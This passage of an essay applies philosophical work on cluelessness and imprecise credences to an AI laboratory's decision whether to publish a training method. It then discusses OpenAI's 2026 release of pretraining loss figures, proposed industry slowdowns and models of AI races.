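Greaves does see a problem when people have some reasons to think one act would have much better long-run effects, other reasons to think the alternative would, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. She calls this complex cluelessness. Her example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. Its evaluators count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving children also changes the size of the population for generations, and there are reasonable arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. The arguments that the world is overpopulated and those that it is underpopulated are not symmetrical, so there is no reason to assume they cancel out.

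Greaves doesn't discuss AI, but we can apply her distinction to the training method in the worked decision. Publishing the method will change which researchers meet at a conference, and perhaps which children they have. Withholding it will do the same in other ways, so these effects cancel in expectation. Acceleration doesn't cancel, because there is a definite reason to expect publication to bring advanced AI forward. Earlier cures and a smaller overhang count in favour of acceleration, and less time for safety work counts against it. To weigh these, the laboratory would have to compare evidence about medicine, safety research and investment, and there is no agreed way to do that.

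A laboratory therefore can't justify p = 0.5 just by observing that the arguments are inconclusive. Greaves says that no remotely plausible principle requires equal credence in a claim and its opposite in such cases. At p = 0.5, the expected benefits and harms of faster progress cancel, so the decision depends only on the 2 units from scrutiny and use. If that were the right credence whenever people couldn't make up their minds, they should publish any method with the slightest side benefit, however much it sped up the field.

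### A range instead of a number

The laboratory could instead hold an imprecise credence, which means keeping every probability that its evidence doesn't rule out and treating none of them as the right one. Greaves explores this as a model of cluelessness, though she allows that the orthodox view, on which each person settles on a single probability, may be correct.

Suppose the laboratory's evidence rules out values of p below 0.4 and above 0.6 but does not favour any value between them. Publishing is worth 200p − 98, which could be anything from −18 to +22, while withholding is worth 0.

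This differs from a tie. A laboratory with p at exactly 0.49 values both options at 0, so an extra benefit of 5 units, perhaps from a data set released with the paper, would make publishing the better option. For the laboratory with a range for p, the same benefit only shifts the possible values of publishing to between −13 and +27. Publishing becomes better at every p in the range only if the extra benefit exceeds 18 units, and worse at every p only if an extra harm exceeds 22.

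Most people would pick either of two equally good options without worrying, unlike Buridan's ass, which starved in the old story because it couldn't choose. They find it much harder to pick when they have serious reasons on each side and suspect that one option is far worse than the other. Greaves thinks this helps to explain why cluelessness is uncomfortable.

### What the decision rules permit

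Since expected value no longer gives a single answer, the laboratory needs another rule. A liberal rule permits any option unless some alternative is better at every p in the range. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) adopt a version of this rule called maximality. They argue that a stricter rule would forbid acts even when no alternative is determinately better. Under the liberal rule, the laboratory may either publish or withhold.

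A restrictive rule permits an option only if no alternative is better at any p in the range. Withholding is better at 0.4 and publishing is better at 0.6, so the rule forbids both. A third approach leaves it indeterminate whether either option is permissible. Greaves finds this the most promising account of the discomfort people feel, but Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) object in *Heuristics for clueless agents* that it gives no guidance in most situations.

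A cautious laboratory might instead choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The lowest expected value is −18 for publishing and 0 for withholding, so it withholds. This rule is less extreme than maximin, which ignores p completely, but it still depends only on the bottom of the range. If p lay between 0.48 and 0.99, the expected value of publishing would lie between −2 and +100, and the laboratory would still withhold.

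The Hurwicz criterion takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected values. With equal weights, publishing scores 2, which is higher than the score for withholding. If the lowest value gets more than 55 per cent of the weight, withholding scores higher. Thorstad and Mogensen object that the criterion depends entirely on the two extremes, which for the long-run future may be extremely good and extremely bad. The choice of weights is also a matter of taste, so two laboratories with the same evidence can reach opposite decisions.

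### Adding the option to wait

Waiting for evidence can narrow the choice. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation of option value, that the evidence is right 60 per cent of the time and the laboratory publishes only if the evidence is favourable. The plan is worth 0.6 × 82 = 49.2 units if faster progress is good and 0.4 × −78 = −31.2 if it is bad, so its expected value is 49.2p − 31.2(1 − p) = 80.4p − 31.2.

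| | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | −18 | 2 | 22 |
| Withhold for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, and publish only after favourable evidence | 1 | 9 | 17 |

Waiting is better than withholding permanently for every p in the range, so even the liberal rule now forbids permanent withholding. It still permits publishing now, which is better than waiting when p is above about 0.56. A laboratory that wants the highest minimum expected value should wait, because the minimum is 1 for waiting, 0 for withholding permanently and −18 for publishing now.

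The plan has this value only if the laboratory keeps to it. After unfavourable evidence, the range for p falls to between 0.31 and 0.5, where late publication is worth between −29 and +2. The liberal rule would still permit the laboratory to publish then. If the laboratory would publish whatever the evidence showed, waiting is worth between −14 and +18 at the outset, and no longer beats withholding at every p.

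The result also depends on the exact inputs. Waiting beats withholding only when p is above 0.388, so if the range began at 0.38 instead of 0.40, the liberal rule would permit permanent secrecy again. The same would happen if the evidence were right only 55 per cent of the time, since waiting would then be worth −3 at p = 0.4. A laboratory that can't justify a single value of p will also struggle to justify exact limits for its range or an exact figure for the quality of future evidence. Thorstad and Mogensen add that gathering evidence also has unknown long-run effects.

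### Considerations nobody has thought of

A range of 0.4 to 0.6 seems reasonable only if the laboratory has thought of most of the important considerations. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, doubts that anyone has. Some possible outcomes haven't occurred to anybody, and people understand the others too vaguely to value them precisely. For example, "AI systems take over" could describe many futures that differ greatly in how good or bad they are. DiGiovanni calls this problem unawareness and builds an argument on it with three premises:

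- To prefer one act to another for its impartial consequences, people need some reason to think that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up every possible consequence, would give it the higher expected value.
- If their understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, they have no such reason in either direction, and they shouldn't force themselves to make a best guess.
- Their understanding of any act's total consequences really is that coarse.

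He concludes that concern for everyone's good, now and in the future, does not justify preferring any act to any other. In the third post of an earlier series, *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), he proposes calculating an act's value under every plausible way of making the vague outcomes precise. One act is better than another only if it does at least as well under all of them.

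Unlike Greaves, DiGiovanni discusses AI directly. He models an intervention meant to make AI safer and finds that its effect is positive on some reasonable estimates and negative on others. He doesn't consider publication, but its record also contains reversals. Christiano, for example, believed that faster progress had turned from good to bad around the time of GPT-3. Kollin and colleagues, who mention AI only in passing, list similar reversals in other fields. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and research on new pathogens, meant to prevent pandemics, could help someone build a weapon.

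DiGiovanni rejects the reply that unknown considerations cancel out because they are as likely to favour one side as the other. Ignorance of the overall direction, DiGiovanni argues, is not evidence of an exact balance. Finding one new consideration also gives people information about what else they may have missed, which would upset any such balance. For instance, a laboratory that hears of the overhang argument for the first time may suspect that it has missed other arguments for faster progress.

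If unknown considerations widened the laboratory's range for p to 0.2–0.8, publishing would be worth between −58 and +62, and waiting between −15 and +33. At some values of p, waiting would no longer beat withholding, so the liberal rule would permit all three options.

In 2021, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill doubted that any plausible degree of imprecision in the estimates would undermine the case for working on the long-term future. They didn't think a reasonable range would include an estimate as low as 0.001 lives saved per $100 spent on AI risk. Kollin and colleagues, who quote them, consider this overconfident. Even if Greaves and MacAskill are right about work that aims to reduce a known danger, the training method has no such aim, so there is less reason to expect its range to be narrow.

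### Giving a best guess anyway

The most common reply to this argument is that people should settle on a number and act on it. Thorstad and Mogensen quote the philosopher John Broome's advice to "do your best with probabilities and values." A laboratory has to either publish or not, and each choice would be correct for some value of p.

DiGiovanni accepts that people must choose, but denies that choosing an option shows they have a reason to prefer it. Someone who has to leave a burning building by one of two identical doors will pick one without evidence that it is better. Some defenders of best guesses answer that intuitions about large questions are probably at least slightly better than chance, which would be enough to favour one option. DiGiovanni thinks nobody can check whether this is true of intuitions about total consequences, and intuitions may track something else. For example,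 the intuitions of people at a laboratory that sells AI products could easily track profit.

Greaves herself raises a more troubling objection. Decisions about which degree to take, whether to have children and whether to go to war all involve serious reasons on both sides that can't be weighed in any standard way. Someone paralysed by every such choice would seem ill rather than especially rational. So either people worry too much about cluelessness in charity, or her three conditions don't identify what is special about the charity case.

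DiGiovanni responds that everyday judgement deserves trust when people understand what causes what and have succeeded in similar cases before. He thinks a best guess stops being justified when the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in a vague picture. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a critique of his argument, objects that the boundary between these cases is unclear, and that people can justify a judgement about the impartial good in at least some contrived cases.

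Deciding whether to publish seems to involve one quantity that a laboratory can estimate and one that it can't. It can estimate how soon a rival will find the same method, because it has seen rivals catch up before and can find out when its guess was wrong. It has no comparable experience with the total effect of faster progress. It could therefore use a best guess for the size of the acceleration and a range for the probability that faster progress is good. If a rival were so close that publication caused only a twentieth of the acceleration, publishing would be worth between 1 and 3 units for probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6, so not knowing whether faster progress is good wouldn't affect the decision.

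### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga argues that a rational person can't have imprecise credences. He imagines someone offered two bets in a row. One wins if a claim is true, the other if it is false, and together they guarantee a profit. Anyone with a precise credence will accept at least one of them. But a person with a wide range of credences may be permitted to refuse each bet in turn, and so give up the guaranteed profit.

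The laboratory could face a similar pair of choices. Suppose it can publish its method and can also fund a campaign that would slow the field by exactly as much as the paper would speed it up. The campaign has its own side benefit of 2 units, so it is worth −98 if faster progress is good and +102 if faster progress is bad. With p between 0.4 and 0.6, each project has an expected value between −18 and +22, and the liberal rule permits the laboratory to refuse both. But doing both would gain it 4 units for certain, because the effects on speed would cancel.

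The usual defence is to judge whole plans instead of single choices. Doing both projects is better than doing neither at every p, so the liberal rule forbids a plan of refusing both. DiGiovanni makes a related reply to money-pump arguments, which aim to show that people who can't compare their options will accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. He says these arguments depend on the assumption that each decision should be judged without regard to earlier ones, which he finds less plausible than his own first premise.

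A drawback of this defence is that whether the laboratory may refuse to fund the campaign depends on whether it has already refused to publish, even though refusing to publish does not change what the campaign would achieve. Elga's argument is a good reason for a laboratory with a range of values for p to plan its decisions together, but it does not help the laboratory choose a single value. A number picked only to avoid losing 4 units would be as arbitrary as before.

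### When the rule permits almost anything

Thorstad and Mogensen object to the liberal rule mainly because it permits far too much. If people are clueless about the long run, going to work has the best consequences on some probabilities and spending the day poisoning pigeons in the park has the best consequences on others, so the liberal rule permits both. Mogensen draws a similar conclusion about charity in an abstract posted by Pablo (2019) in *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*. He argues that a permissive rule is in tension with many of the priorities that effective altruists have proposed.

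When publishing and withholding are both permissible, there is a risk that a laboratory will choose between them on commercial grounds. It can release the methods that attract customers, withhold the ones that help competitors, and defend every decision by saying that nobody knows whether faster progress is good. An outsider couldn't show that any one of these decisions was wrong.

Kollin and colleagues reply that we shouldn't judge whether a range correctly describes someone's beliefs by whether we like the decisions that follow from it. That is a fair point about belief, but the laboratory still has to decide whether to publish. People who accept the argument have proposed several ways to make that decision.

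Some people rely on reasons that don't concern total consequences. DiGiovanni stresses that his conclusion applies only to impartial altruism and similarly far-reaching values. Honesty and compassion still count, and they rule out poisoning the pigeons. Similarly, a laboratory might publish because it promised its junior researchers credit for their work, or withhold a paper because a partner shared data in confidence. Such reasons are often clear, but they have little to do with whether the field should move faster, and a laboratory that made no promises may have no such reasons.

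Others use heuristics, simple procedures that deliberately ignore some of the information. Thorstad and Mogensen separate the question of what to do from the question of how to decide, which they think is often easier to answer. Someone with a billion dollars to give away should study the long-term effects in detail. Someone with $500 should leave the decision to a better-equipped organisation if possible, and otherwise do a hurried version of the same study. Someone deciding whether to get out of bed should decide without studying the long-term effects. By analogy, a leading laboratory with a major new method should investigate before publishing, a student with a minor result could ask an experienced group, and most papers need no analysis of whether they accelerate AI progress.

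Ignoring information can even improve accuracy. The expected error of a statistical model has three parts:

expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

Bias is a tendency to be wrong in one direction, and variance is how much the predictions change when the model is fitted to different data. Suppose someone predicts how long cars last from their make and design, then adds the driver's weight to the model. This reduces bias very little but increases variance, because the model can now fit accidental patterns in the data, so it predicts new cases less accurately. A laboratory that adds twenty speculative effects to its estimate of p may make the estimate less accurate for the same reason.

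But people can check predictions about cars, whereas nobody has seen how a rule for publishing AI research turns out over centuries. *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?* asks why procedures that work on a local scale should also work for the very long term. The heuristics are more convincing as advice on how much effort to spend on a decision than as evidence about which decision is best.

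### Setting aside what one is clueless about

Bracketing is a more formal proposal. Kollin and colleagues illustrate it with a choice between a charity that protects children from malaria and one that grants wishes to sick children. The first gives a child 10 units and the second gives a different child 1. Future generations lose 100 units if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30 per cent after a donation to the wish charity, but anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent after one to the malaria charity, because it increases the population. The expected value is therefore 6 units for the wish charity and anywhere from −60 to +15 for the malaria charity, so neither is clearly better. Under bracketing, donors set aside the future generations, about whom they are clueless, and choose the malaria charity because 10 units is more than 1.

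The simplest version, bottom-up bracketing, ignores every individual for whom it is unclear which option is better. This can favor the worse option. Suppose option A gives 1 unit to Ann and 10 units to either Bob or Carol. Option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 units to whichever of Bob and Carol would get nothing under A. If nobody has any idea which of the two that will be, bottom-up bracketing ignores both and chooses A because it is better for Ann. Yet B always produces 20 units and A only 11. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing, which looks for the largest groups for which one option is clearly better. Here that group is all three people, so top-down bracketing chooses B. Some still defend the bottom-up version, and in *Results*, a judge of a 2026 competition for critiques of the cluelessness argument praised the clarity of an entry that did so.

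If the laboratory in the worked decision sets aside the effects of acceleration, it is left with the 2 units from scrutiny and use and should publish. But Kollin and colleagues set aside beneficiaries, not types of effect, so the result depends on how the laboratory divides the beneficiaries. Faster AI progress would also affect the researchers who would use the method. If the laboratory is clueless about what acceleration would do to each of them, it has to set them all aside and has no basis left for a decision. If it instead divides people's lives into short periods, as Kollin and colleagues suggest, the next few months may contain the benefit of scrutiny and very little acceleration, in which case it should publish.

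Even then, a tiny effect would determine whether the laboratory publishes. If preparing the paper took 3 units of working time, as in the example about MIRI, that would be enough reason to withhold it. The size of the acceleration would make no difference, even if it were a thousand times larger.

Bracketing also makes it hard to justify waiting. In the worked decision, nearly all the value of waiting comes from learning about the effects that the laboratory has set aside. A commenter on *Bracketing cluelessness*, an online introduction to the idea, notes that the value of information can be bracketed away too. Kollin and colleagues concede that their theory may not always recommend gathering information that would end the cluelessness, even when doing so seems clearly right. They are more confident about their answer to another problem, which is that bracketing can rank three options in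 a circle. They rule out any plan that involves choosing a clearly worse option along the way, and apply bracketing only to the remaining plans.

They conclude that bracketing favours near-term causes over attempts to shape the distant future. For decisions about publishing AI research, this would give more weight to patients who might soon benefit and less to the risk that humanity loses its long-term future. It wouldn't automatically favour faster AI progress, since advanced AI may arrive soon enough to endanger people alive today.

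### Hedging

Greaves observes that many people respond to cluelessness by hedging. They give to charity, but less than they would if they were sure it did good. A laboratory could hedge by publishing part of its work. If publishing half the work has half of every effect, it is worth between −9 and +11 when p lies between 0.4 and 0.6. This limits the possible loss, but the laboratory is as clueless about whether to publish half as it was about whether to publish everything.

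A better hedge would reduce the acceleration without losing much of the benefit. Suppose the laboratory publishes its results and tests but leaves out the details that rivals need. If this causes a tenth of the acceleration and keeps the full 2 units of benefit, it is worth 20p − 8, or between 0 and +4. That is at least as good as withholding at every p in the range, so the laboratory need not decide whether faster progress is good. But readers can check less when the details are missing. If only 1 unit of the benefit remained, the release would be worth between −1 and +3, and the laboratory would have to cut the acceleration to a twentieth before it could ignore p.

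## OpenAI's training-loss figures (November 2026): publishing in order to slow down

OpenAI made a partial release of this kind on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal measurements of how well its models predict text. He left out the methods behind the models. He accepted that the figures would help competitors, but hoped they would also help the industry agree to slow down.

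### What the figures measure

Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, and it produces the base model. OpenAI tracks this stage by log-perplexity, the base model's average error on text it did not train on. If the model gives the correct token a probability q, its error on that token is −ln q. A log-perplexity of 0.99 therefore means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e^−0.99, or 37 per cent. (This assumes natural logarithms, which are standard in the field.)

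OpenAI's test text is a fixed sample of its own computer code.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, which could reason usefully in steps |
| about 0.76 | 47% | the model that began solving open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | new capabilities that he expects but can't name |

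*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis of the last 13 base models since GPT-3.5, finds that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, OpenAI would lower log-perplexity from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the older rate.

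Pachocki did not disclose the models' size, training methods, data mixture or the amount of computing power used. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that leading laboratories usually treat even the scores as trade secrets.

### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki's argument for a limit starts with mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and important results came one after another once it switched to the model at 0.76. He thinks AI could make a similar leap in pretraining research as soon as 2027. AI would help with safety research too, but he doubts safety would advance fast enough to make the full acceleration acceptable.

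He therefore wants developers to agree on a level of log-perplexity, combined with other measurements, that none of them will pass until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. PYMNTS notes that he set no first limit or date. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters pointed out that he also didn't say who would verify that a developer had reached the milestone.

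Better algorithms would steadily weaken a limit on computing power, such as the one MIRI's team proposed. A limit on log-perplexity applies to the result, however the developer achieved it. Partly for this reason, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, quoted by the blogger thezvi, preferred it to a computing limit. Developers also measure this loss during training, so they could stop before exceeding the limit.

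But a model can become much more capable without a lower log-perplexity. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning does not improve the score. As thezvi points out, OpenAI's base models improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while reasoning and other training after the base-model stage greatly expanded what the finished models could do. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have permitted most of that progress.

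It is also hard to know where to set the limit. Some of the text is unpredictable even in principle, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is. If the floor were 0.30, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 13 per cent of the avoidable error. If it were 0.60, the same fall would remove 38 per cent. Pachocki expects small improvements to bring larger gains in intelligence near the floor, so a given fall in log-perplexity would be less safe there.

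### Microsoft's score and the pressure on Anthropic

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, soon reported that the company's new base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. If OpenAI's recent pace continued, a developer at 0.819 would be about four and a half months behind one at 0.76.

Few others could make this comparison. OpenAI's code is private, and Microsoft ran the test with OpenAI's permission. Microsoft also uses the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. This matters because the score is the total error divided by the number of tokens. Suppose two models each predict the same 1,000 bytes of text with a total error of 200. If one tokenizer divides the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the first model scores 0.8 and the second 1.0. Suleyman suggests dividing by the number of bytes instead, which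 would give both models 0.2. Developers would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Nathan Calvin, a commentator, suspected that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic contained equivalent scores, and argued that OpenAI's release showed such scores couldn't be very commercially sensitive. That doesn't quite follow, because OpenAI may have accepted a real commercial loss. thezvi asked Anthropic and Google to publish their scores even if outsiders couldn't compare them across companies, since a company's progress from one model to the next is informative by itself.

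Anthropic may have legal reasons to wait. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and US securities rules restrict what it can say until 14 December. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets investors sue if a company leaves important facts out of the document it files before selling shares. If Anthropic released a revealing score now, investors might ask why it wasn't in that document. thezvi raises both problems but doesn't know how serious they are. The restrictions evidently don't rule out all public statements, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on AI policy on 30 November.

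### How much the acceleration means

The change in early 2026 may reflect OpenAI's recent history more than AI in general. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this account, the fast improvement should end once OpenAI has used up the backlog. gw criticises Cotra and Denain for omitting this explanation, but does not claim that it is certainly right.

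Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

Other doubts concern the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might be an artefact, which thezvi thought unlikely but possible because the test sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one packs more text into each token and OpenAI didn't correct for that, the later scores look worse than they should. Progress before 2026 would then have been faster than the graph suggests, and the change of pace less sudden. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind raised the more basic objection that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

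These doubts matter for the decision to publish because a rival or investor who reads the graph as a lasting sevenfold acceleration may rush to keep up with a speedup that is already ending.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

Pachocki's proposal came after several from Anthropic. In June, Anthropic called for the industry to have the option of pausing, and offered to slow down if its rivals did too. Tech Trenches' commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* dismissed the offer as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because one rival would always refuse. In September, Amodei asked the industry in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees, and OpenAI made the same promise.

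In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He rejected a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. But he wanted governments to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, and Amodei wanted a law requiring every leading laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days.

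Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, so only Anthropic can say whether the delay happened. The company had a legal incentive to be truthful, because it had already told investors, in a filing of 26 October, about a delay of more than a month. But smaller research projects continued during the delay and will recover some of the lost time. An outside evaluator could check a limit on log-perplexity more directly by running the test, if the developer supplied the right model.

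### Whether rivals should know each other's position

Competitors can tell from a published score how close the race is. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the effect of this knowledge. In the model, each team has a level of skill and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures hostility between the teams.

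Suppose everyone knows that the leader's skill exceeds the runner-up's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which is then also roughly its payoff. Letting the leader win gives the runner-up s(1 − e). Overtaking is the better choice whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader can afford a safety level of only:

s = Δ/e (or 1, if Δ is larger than e)

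With full hostility (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader takes a fifth of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

A team that knows only its own skill has to guess how close its rival is. If two fully hostile teams are in this position and their skills could each be anything from 0 to 2, each sets its safety level at half its skill, and the average chance of disaster is 33 per cent. When both know each other's skill, it rises to 42 per cent. Much of the difference comes from cases where both teams are strong and evenly matched, because they take almost full precautions when each knows only its own skill and almost none when both know each other's. The difference disappears if skills range only from 0 to 1, where the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent either way.

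In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also consider less decisive races, in which a small lead raises the chance of winning only a little. They find that when capabilities are public, teams that learn they are far apart compete less, but teams that learn they are close cut corners to win. The danger from close competition outweighs the benefit only in highly decisive races. In less decisive ones, public knowledge of capabilities makes everyone better off on average.

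They also find that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser's choices strongly affect safety compared with the winner's. This seems relevant to AI, since a laboratory in second place can also cause a serious accident.

So far, a small lead has not seemed to give any AI developer a decisive advantage. Several companies have stayed within months of one another, and each has found customers. But if AI takes over much of pretraining research in 2027, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can close it. So Pachocki's forecast, which is his main reason for publishing, is also a reason to think publishing is dangerous.

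Neither result settles whether he was right, because in both models teams choose their precautions separately. Pachocki wanted to make a joint limit possible, and developers can't agree on one without some measure of how far along each of them is.

### The case against secrecy

In *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Kokotajlo argued that a company shouldn't build AGI without telling the public how far it has got. If it worked in secret, only a small group of employees could look for faults in the system, and many of the people best able to find them work elsewhere. Secrecy would also let a few executives or officials decide what the most powerful AI was for before anyone else knew it existed.

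The usual objection to transparency is that it speeds up competitors, and this applies most strongly to publishing a training method. Outsiders can learn that a company's AI has begun to automate research, and ask whether the company's precautions are adequate, without knowing the method. But to find faults in the system, they need access to it and some knowledge of how the developer trained it. A log-perplexity score provides neither, so OpenAI's disclosure addresses Kokotajlo's worry about hidden power better than his worry about undiscovered faults.

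### Measurements without methods

OpenAI's figures still give competitors some guidance. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Raschka welcomes them as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining continues to improve. A developer that had moved money away from pretraining because it seemed to have stopped improving now has a reason to move some back. The score at which mathematical ability appeared is less useful to rivals, because they can't run OpenAI's test on their own models.

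A published score is more informative to rivals when they know what resources were used to reach it. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), a Brazilian report, gives 2.8 trillion parameters as the size of the model Suleyman apparently tested. Microsoft trained it on 16,000 Nvidia chips for 38 days, or about 14.6 million chip-hours. Together with the score of 0.819, these figures show roughly how much computing power is enough to reach that score. A competitor with access to the test could also see whether its own training was less efficient. Microsoft had less to learn from OpenAI's disclosure than most rivals, since it has a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032.

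In the worked decision, suppose the laboratory publishes a score and keeps the training method private. The score speeds up the field by a tenth as much as the method would, or 10 units, and has the usual 2 units of benefit from scrutiny. It may also lead to an agreement that slows the field by 100 units. If a is the chance of such an agreement, the average acceleration is 10 − 100a, and the expected value is:

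(10 − 100a)(2p − 1) + 2

| Chance of an agreement | Average acceleration | Value at p = 0.2 | Value at p = 0.5 | Value at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | −4 | 2 | 8 |
| 5% | +5 | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| 10% | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | −10 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

A laboratory at p = 0.2 should publish if the chance of an agreement is above about 7 per cent. One at p = 0.8 should publish only if that chance is below about 13 per cent, because it doesn't want the field to slow down. If the chance is 10 per cent, both should publish, even though they disagree about whether faster progress is good.

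### Judging the result

Future scores won't show whether Pachocki's disclosure slowed the field. If OpenAI's log-perplexity falls more slowly in 2027, the cause might be an agreement, the end of the overhang gw describes, or log-perplexity nearing its floor.

Pachocki's figures can't have caused Anthropic's decision to delay, because Anthropic had disclosed the delay to investors four weeks before his post. Microsoft published its score in response to him, which shows that one disclosure can prompt another, but Microsoft didn't slow down as a result.

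Better evidence that the disclosure slowed the field would be a signed numerical limit with a common test and an outside verifier, followed by a developer stopping a training run because of that limit. Evidence that it sped up the field would be rivals moving money and staff into pretraining after 22 November and citing the figures as a reason. Most such decisions appear only in internal plans, which outside evaluators could read if companies gave them the access they promised. thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.
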